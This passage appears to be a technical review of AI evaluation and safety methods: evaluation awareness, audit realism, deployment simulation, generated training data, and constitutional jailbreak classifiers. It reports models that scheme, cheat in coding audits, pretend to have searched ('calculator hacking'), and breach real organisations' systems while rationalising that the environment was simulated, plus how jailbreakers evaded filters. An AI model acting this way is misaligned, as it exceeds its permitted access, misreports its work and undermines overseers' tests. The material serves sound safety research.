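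Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. About 11% of the variation in their verdicts on real conversations came from an irrelevant factor, which model had written the replies. Every model doing the sorting rated transcripts from Claude models as the most natural. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect.

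These results show that models can recognise tests when asked to, which is different from doing so unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of all six models examined to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of recognition was measured.

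There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but it is uneven. During a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training, OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the finished model, this kind of reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. When OpenAI trained o3 against scheming, covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the company cautioned that better test recognition might have confounded the result. Recognising a test does not reliably lead to good behaviour. In many of the same environments, o3 reasoned increasingly about how its work would be graded, yet misbehaved as often as before or more.

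### Making simulated tests more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before it reaches the target and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The researchers also rewrote the seeds to include more concrete detail. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated test recognition by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the filter alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. However, the more realistic scenarios buried the temptation among mundane material, so some targets never noticed it and passed without being tested on it.

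Counting what the target writes about tests also misses anything it does not write down. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead shows a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one real, and measures how often it fails to pick out the audit. This "realism win rate" would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. In 50 audits for reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated at about the same rate with or without these resources.

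Slater and colleagues got a different result. Their real codebase reduced cheating in two pairs, the same two in which the judges found the audits clearly more realistic. These targets may cheat less when the work looks real, or the codebase may have limited the auditor to situations with less temptation to cheat. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Adding real resources to a test does not help when the scenario itself is suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues found a win rate near zero even with real resources. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The post *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes generators whose individual prompts were hard to distinguish from real ones,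 but which did not make whole audits more realistic. Dish, an add-on from Meridian Labs, leaves the auditor less to invent. It runs the target inside the software it is actually used in, with its real system prompt and tools, so the auditor only plays the user.

### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with millions of users can start from what those users write. In 2025, OpenAI began replacing an older test set, on which its models had become nearly perfect, with long conversations representative of real use. It has also collected real prompts on which earlier models failed. These prompts are good for stress tests, but because they were selected for failures, a developer cannot use them to measure how often failures occur in real use.

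Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave after release. The method takes conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the same grading model reviews real traffic, so the estimate can be checked against the new model's actual behaviour.

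The method largely removes the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Where the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams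 and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers can reduce. Rare disasters are a harder problem, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

Tools complicate the method because their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to detect, so OpenAI has another model simulate the results. In a comparison like that of Kissane and colleagues, the simulated continuation passed for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool calls, and read-only network services.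 This result came from coding sessions of OpenAI's own staff, for which the company had all these records.

Outsiders have no such logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their estimates for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. The errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents as for the rest.

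Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by their behaviour on WildChat and compared the result with a published ranking from Petri. For the 11 models on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.973. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations. It could also mean that Petri's averages mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, and not the rare, serious misbehaviour that its scenarios are designed to bring out. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open, but the second explanation seems at least as likely, because so few seeds test for any one serious behaviour.

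### When a real environment passes for a test

GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, taking 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Kissane and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests. Mistaking real activity for a test may do little harm in a chat, but in 2026 it contributed to break-ins at real organisations.

That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts had stated that the environment was a simulation without internet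 access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. Unlike Petri's invented tools, the tools in these tests were real and had real effects.

The three models reacted differently to signs that they had left the exercise. The oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on, in some runs arguing that a real company must be part of the challenge. Another noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. That date was correct. In a Petri scenario, an old date can reveal the test, but here the model took the true date as a sign of one. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic is right to treat this as only a hint of improvement, since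 the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives two preliminary diagnoses. The models may have interpreted the evidence to fit their original belief (motivated reasoning), and they may have been reckless in pursuing a narrow task. The paper also cites the set-up as a cause, but the false statement about the internet connection cannot explain everything. CNA reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen Claude Mythos 5, the model that had taken the date as a sign of staging, perform unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately gave it access.

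Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction applies whether or not the model has internet access, while a false claim could lead a model to dismiss every sign of the real internet as part of the simulation.

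## Generated data for training more robust and fairer models

When tests expose a weakness in a model, developers usually try to correct it with further training, which requires more examples of what the model gets wrong. Such examples may be rare, private or expensive to collect, but a generator can produce them in any number. Training on generated examples helped a great deal in some experiments, but in others it worked no better than simple edits of the images the researchers already had.

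### From generator to training set

The developers first train a generator on their examples, or adapt an existing one, so that it takes a label as input. They then decide how many examples they want of each class or group, generate them, and discard those that fail a check, for instance because a separate classifier disagrees with the label. Finally, they train the model on real and generated examples together, minimising

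L(θ) = (1 − ρ) · L_real(θ) + ρ · L_gen(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_real and L_gen are its average losses on real and generated examples, and ρ is the share of generated examples in each training batch, which can differ greatly from their share in the whole dataset. With 50,000 real images, 50 million generated ones and ρ = 0.8, a fifth of every batch is real, so each real image counts 250 times as much as a generated one.

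A generative model can produce an image of a similar rash on another person, with different skin and in different light, whereas flipping or cropping a photograph only gives the same rash on the same patient. *Doctor Approved* (2025) describes a method that redraws a real skin photograph to show a different disease, so that a classifier trained on the results is less likely to associate a disease with a part of the body.

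A generator cannot add facts about the world that its training data lack, but it can still help a classifier. It has often learned from more data than the classifier, such as unlabelled images or millions of pictures from elsewhere. Even if both learned from the same pictures, the generator can fill the gaps between them with plausible new examples, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise its training set. Developers can also generate more examples of groups that are underrepresented in the original collection.

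### Resisting small pixel changes

The gap-filling effect is easiest to see in adversarial training, which makes a classifier f resistant to small malicious changes. It solves

min over θ of Σ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The usual search for an adversarial example approximates the inner maximum, typically in ten small steps for each training image. Training then adjusts the network to give the changed image its original label. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, usually by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

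Adversarial training tends to overfit, with training loss still falling while robust accuracy on new images gets worse. Gowal and colleagues (2021) added images from a diffusion model to the training set, and Wang and colleagues (2023) did the same with a better model. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists their best robust accuracies as 66.1% and 70.7%. Wang's diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the improvement did not come from extra real images.

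*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares Wang's results with ordinary adversarial training. The two numbers in a network's name give its depth and width.

| Generated images | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
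| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The much larger network probably accounts for part of the last increase. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, kept the network fixed and varied only ρ. Under an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone, 71.3% at ρ = 0.5, 73.8% at ρ = 0.9, and 73.6% with no real images. Their network was a vision transformer, a design that needs a lot of data, so the figure for real images alone is especially low. A larger version, trained for longer, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, the highest of these results.

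More images will not solve the problem entirely. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% with 300 million generated images. They also trained networks of many sizes on images of varying quality and fitted a formula to the results. Better images gave more robustness, but the formula predicts a plateau near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. This may be because a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a person sees in images this small. In a small study with human participants, the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the attacked test images, so a network marked wrong on one of these may be right.

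The resistance also carries over only partly to other attacks. Against attacks that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, Huang and colleagues report 62.3% accuracy without generated images, 70.3% with 20 million, and 69.8% with 50 million and the larger network.

### Diagnosing patients from other hospitals

A medical classifier often does worse at a new hospital, where the patients, equipment and mix of diseases differ from those in its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, can affect some groups of patients more than others. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that fairness achieved on familiar data does not transfer to shifted data. A useful test of fairness therefore has to include patients from other hospitals.

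Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested generated training data on three kinds of medical image. They trained diffusion models on labelled and unlabelled images, with the diagnosis as input and sometimes also the patient's sex or the hospital. They then generated equal numbers of images for each group, keeping each disease as common as in the original data. They trained the classifier on a mix of real and generated images, tuning the proportion for each task, and measured fairness by the gap in performance between the best and worst groups.

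The tissue-sample task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using images from five hospitals. Combining generated images with random colour changes improved accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% over a classifier trained without augmentation. But the improvement over colour changes alone was only 3.2%, so most of the gain did not require a generator.

For chest X-rays, the classifier was trained on 201,055 images from one collection and tested on 17,723 from another. Adding generated images to the training data raised the average AUROC for five diseases by 5.2%, which would take a score of 0.75 to 0.79. It also reduced the performance gap between men and women by 44.6%.

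The largest gains came with skin photographs. To imitate a severe shortage, Ktena and colleagues removed training images until at most 100 labelled images of the under-represented sex remained. Sensitivity to three kinds of skin cancer rose by 27.3% on patients from the same source as the training data. On Australian patients it rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. These gains are impressive, but the test was artificially difficult, and the generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so the Australian data was not entirely new to the system. The improvement was smaller for X-rays, where the generator was not trained on any images from the second collection.

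Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, repeated the X-ray experiment on a larger scale. Their generator, RoentGen-v2, takes a radiologist's findings and the patient's age, sex and race as a text prompt. They used it to make 565,154 images. They then trained classifiers either on a mix of real and generated images or on generated images first and then only on real ones. The real training images came from MIMIC. They tested the classifiers on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions, and the table gives the AUROC for each test set.

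| Test set | Real images only | Mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing helped on three of the four unfamiliar test sets, which supports the earlier finding, but had no effect on familiar data or on VinDr. Training in two stages helped on all the test data, perhaps because the final stage corrects errors that the classifier learned from generated images. With this method, a classifier trained with fewer than 10,000 real images matched one trained on all 66,000.

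The effect on fairness was less consistent. Two-stage training narrowed the performance gap between groups by an average of 16% on unfamiliar data. On PadChest, however, the gap between groups defined by sex and age widened from 0.295 to 0.315, although every group's score improved. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports smaller differences between groups.

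### Errors that generated images bring in

A generated image can have the wrong label, as in testing, but in training the classifier learns the error. In the 2023 preprint by Ktena and colleagues, three dermatologists each looked at 488 generated skin photographs and found only half good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended disease 56% of the time, compared with 54% for dermatologists on real photographs. The usable images were therefore about as recognisable as real ones, but the rest may have added little except noise.

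Moroianu and colleagues filtered their generated X-rays automatically. They rejected an image if separate classifiers predicted a different sex or race from the one in the prompt, or an age that differed by more than 7 years. After three further failed attempts, they dropped the prompt. The filter did not check for disease, and the images were less reliable in this respect. A classifier that detected five diseases with an average AUROC of 0.88 on real X-rays scored 0.81 on the generated ones.

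The filter's results also show that a generator can work much worse for a small group. The researchers wrote about 155,900 prompts for each of four racial groups. They obtained more than 155,600 acceptable images each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only 97,903 for Asian patients, who had the fewest real images in the training data (2,452). Nearly all of the 58,558 discarded prompts must therefore have been for Asian patients, though the classifier that judged race may have mistakenly caused some of these rejections. The group that most needed extra images got the fewest, and a developer who looked only at the overall rejection rate of 9.4% would not have noticed.

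Even correctly labelled generated images can mislead a classifier if they carry traces of the generator. Suppose a developer has 950 real scans of healthy patients and 50 of sick ones, and adds 900 generated scans of sick patients to balance the classes. A classifier that learns to label generated scans sick and real scans healthy will be right on 1,850 of the 1,900 training scans, or 97%, but it will miss every sick patient in a hospital, where all scans are real.

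Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) produced this failure deliberately in *Synthetic Simplicity*. They trained a classifier to distinguish two ultrasound views of the heart, using only real images of the two-chamber view and only generated images of the four-chamber view. Its accuracy on real four-chamber images was close to zero. When each view had about the same proportion of real and generated images, the problem disappeared. Developers should therefore add generated images to every class in similar proportions, even though only the rare class needs them. The sampling method of Ktena and colleagues makes this easy because it keeps the original balance of diseases.

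Generators also tend to produce textbook cases. Ktena and colleagues suggest that their images helped for this reason, since clear examples of each disease make a classifier less dependent on how common the disease was in the training data. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) attribute a failure to the same tendency. They had 362 photographs of simulated injuries, taken with actors and dummies to train a robot that assesses casualties after a disaster. The photographs varied widely in light, angle and dirt. The researchers used seven generative methods to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class, and compared these methods with AugMix, which combines simple edits of real images.

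None of the seven generative methods consistently beat AugMix across five tasks. Some generators nearly copied their training images, and others produced impossible anatomy. Many of the plausible images showed the wound clearly and in good light, which made them easier to classify than real ones. The validation set was small and the researchers did not tune each method exhaustively, so a better generator might do better. Clear, typical images can help when the mix of diseases changes, but they are of little use when the hard cases are dark, dirty or partly hidden and the generator never produces them.

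Selecting the most typical generated images does not necessarily help either. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) found that scans selected this way could still blur the boundary between classes for one type of classifier, and warns that the risk grows with the share of generated scans.

### Examples of good conduct for language models

Developers can also correct a language model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on generated conversations in which an assistant behaves well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, automates this process. The system starts from one example of bad behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. An agent proposes variations on the situation, measures how often the model fails on each, and uses the results to choose the next variations. For each variation, it generates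 20 queries that might provoke the failure and 20 harmless counterparts, such as conversations in which the user's objection is correct. Without these counterparts, the model could learn to reject every objection.

A second agent fine-tunes the model and adjusts the proportions over many rounds. It also mixes in ordinary training queries paired with the model's own earlier answers, so the model keeps its other abilities. The aim was a failure rate below 5% and a drop of at most one point on general ability tests. Some types of situation were held out of training for a final check.

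Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, had a failure rate of 5.3% for giving in to users on these held-out types. On an independent test of the same tendency, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that new situations from the same generator are easier than situations from elsewhere. Qwen's general ability barely changed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent had to make 85% of the training mix ordinary data to protect the model's abilities, and the failure rate fell by only about 2 points. Settings that had worked for Qwen cut Llama's score on one ability test from 46% to 12%, so a value of ρ that suits one model can badly damage another.

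Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave a coding agent more freedom. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to restore the safety of a version of Gemma 4 12B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The agent could test its attempts repeatedly on 338 development questions, while another 337 were held out for the final check. In 12 hours, the agent tried many training sets and chose one with 1,098 generated conversations. In one conversation, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished before it has begun. The assistant refuses and offers to help write an honest update.

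A grading model judged every answer to the holdout questions three times.

| Model | Judgements of harmful help | Judgements of needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Safety removed | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| After fine-tuning | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The fine-tuned model gave harmful help less often than the official one, but it refused harmless requests more often, by 7.2 percentage points, which exceeded the experiment's limit of 5. The agent had stayed within this limit on the development questions, so reusing them for selection had made the result look better than it was. Even the holdout set was a mild test, because its questions came from the same two public collections as the development questions.

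In this experiment, a much stronger model wrote the training conversations, so part of the improvement may be imitation of that model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, banned training data from stronger models. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to users. For all ten, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. Methods tuned on a single test did not generalise this way, so broad, independent tests seem to matter as much as the source of the data. Anthropic reports surprising gains from changing the training examples themselves, both by improving the quality of the model responses and by making simple variations, such as adding descriptions of tools that the conversation never uses.

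### Generators that learn from generators

In all these cases, the generator learned from real data, or was at least anchored to it, and its output then trained a different model. A different problem arises when generators learn from the output of earlier generators, as can happen when developers collect training data from the web that includes generated text and pictures. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and after enough rounds the output barely resembles the original data.

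When each generator is trained only on the previous one's images, rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 2 of 100 training images show a rare disease, and a generator reproduces this share perfectly. Each generated image has a 2% chance of showing the disease, so the probability that none of 100 new images does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none does, the disease is missing from all later rounds. Otherwise, the next round starts from the new count, perhaps 1 or 4. The probability that the disease has vanished is just over half after five rounds and about 70% after ten. Real generators also make systematic errors, which can accumulate over the rounds too.

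The example depends on throwing the real images away. If the original 100 remain in the training set next to 100 generated ones, at least 2 of the 200 images always show the disease, and its share cannot fall below 1%. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that a language model deteriorated only slightly when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add new data to old instead of replacing it. In a simple regression model, they showed that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the error stays below

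1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its value in the first round.

Keeping real data limits the damage but cannot supply cases that the original collection lacked. It also requires developers to know which data are real. Ktena and colleagues recommend marking every synthetic image that enters a medical database, because another team may later use the database for a different purpose.

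## Safety classifiers trained on generated data

A language model can write the labeled messages used to train a chatbot's filter, so the operator no longer needs people to label thousands of them. The operator writes down the rules, and can extend the filter to a new kind of harm by editing those rules and generating a new training set. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers this way and published the method in January 2025.

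In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a chatbot to give detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that an amateur who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions and can't tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful.

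### From written rules to a training set

The system has an input classifier for the user's messages and an output classifier for the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained them as follows:

1. They wrote a constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines.
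2. A helpful-only model, one without training to refuse, wrote queries covering both lists. It then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. Another language model removed any refusals that had slipped in. Otherwise some refusals would have carried the label "harmful".
4. Language models translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompts, and applied known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. These changes are meant to keep the meaning, and so the label.
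5. For automated red teaming, the helpful-only model received descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
6. The researchers added large pools of harmless queries and answers, which came from outside contractors and not from users.
7. They fine-tuned language models on the result.

The constitution's list of permitted content matters as much as its list of forbidden content. A filter for the home-repair chatbot might learn to block every mention of a lock if it were trained only on questions about burglary. If the constitution also permits questions about replacing one's own lock, the generator writes examples of both permitted and forbidden questions about locks.

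### Stopping an answer midway

A chatbot shows its answer while it is still writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A classifier that scored only complete answers would either keep the user waiting or raise the alarm after the user had read everything. The output classifier therefore estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

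L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T.

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far from its original training.

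Suppose the classifier has read 40 tokens of a harmful 200-token answer, and its estimate p_k of the probability that the answer is harmful is 0.2. This adds 1.61 to the loss, whereas an estimate of 0.9 would add only 0.11. Training therefore rewards the classifier for predicting early whether an answer will be harmful. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as p_k passes a threshold, and the user sees only the text before that point.

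The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score ends the answer even if the rest would have been harmless. To reflect this, the researchers gradually replaced p_k in training with the highest score so far. They made the change gradually because starting with the highest score can make training unstable, since only one token per answer then contributes to learning.

### What 3,000 hours of attacks found

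Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. About 183 participated actively. They received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten. The researchers used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they write "over 3,000".

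A language model graded each answer against points that an unguarded model usually covers, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. No participant matched the full detail of an unguarded model on more than six questions, even with all their reports combined. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading by rewording questions until they sounded harmless, or by drawing out very long answers that happened to touch on many of the listed points.

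Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial success might not be enough for an attacker. They treat a weapons project as a series of independent steps, with a 60% chance that the attacker gets a detailed answer at each. For a ten-step project, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could do better by retrying failed steps or looking up the answers elsewhere.

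The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for practical use. For the next version, the researchers wrote a new constitution on chemical weapons with many more permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds, and based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

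The paper's abstract gives these figures together with the 3,000 hours, but the figures and the hours come from tests of different systems. People attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few false alarms was tested only automatically. The increase of 0.38 points is also based on only 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

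The researchers also prompted the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the filtering, giving it written instructions and up to 32 examples. The trained Haiku classifiers blocked more attacks and refused fewer ordinary conversations than Sonnet did, and they cost less. They improved with more training data and more kinds of augmentation, both of which are cheap to add when a model writes the data.

### Reading the question and the answer together

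A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described attacks that got past the older design. Some worked because the output classifier was given only the answer, which looked innocent without the question. Disguising requests and answers tends to make the chatbot less capable. Two attacks that used other kinds of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

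The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the question and then keeps checking the answer alongside the question as the chatbot writes. It uses about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. The researchers developed two versions that use less compute and had people attack all of them. In the table, a serious vulnerability is a strategy that got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

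| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust, since its rate of vulnerabilities per query is about half that of the older design. But the counts are small. Suppose the two designs were equally vulnerable. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

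Σ C(15, k) · 0.245^k · 0.755^(15−k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2,

which is about 0.25. In other words, two equally vulnerable designs would produce a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about one time in four. The calculation also treats queries as independent. In practice, one tester may send thousands while refining a single idea, which makes the evidence weaker still.

The same test comparing the cascade with the probe to the older design gives a probability of about 0.15. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 0.045. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although nobody planned the pooling in advance, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. The design also makes sense in principle, because the classifier has more information.

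### Cheap checks first

Most traffic is obviously harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of it wastes computing power. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers and e is the share of traffic passed on, the average cost per exchange is

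c₁ + e · c₂.

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute on average as running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because the second checks whatever it flags, but the second never checks the attacks that the first misses. If the first passes on 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. The researchers therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

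No participant in the bounty programme found a single strategy that got answers to all eight questions from the cascade that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, after substantial effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that more skilled or better-equipped people would find.

### Using the chatbot's own activations

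For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a chatbot processes each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

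The 2025 loss causes a problem when a probe is trained to stop answers midway, because it compares every token with the label of the whole answer. For example, two answers might both begin by explaining how locks work, before one recommends a lock for the user's own door and the other explains how to get past a neighbour's. The opening is harmless in both, but if the two kinds of answer are equally common, the loss pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for the opening towards 50%.

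The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not cause an alarm, and weighted each position's loss by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ was 1. If the scores at two positions are −3 and 3, the weights are 0.25% and 99.75%. In a harmful answer, a low score for the harmless opening then costs the probe almost nothing. In a harmless answer, a confident alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

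On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did. Developers who can reach a chatbot only through its maker's service can't build such a probe, because they have no access to the chatbot's activations.

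In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. The decision on those exchanges then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. From December 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial they call a shadow deployment, and it flagged 0.05%. They compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but most of the apparent improvement did not come from the new architecture, since their own updated version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The clear gain is in compute, with the new system using about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

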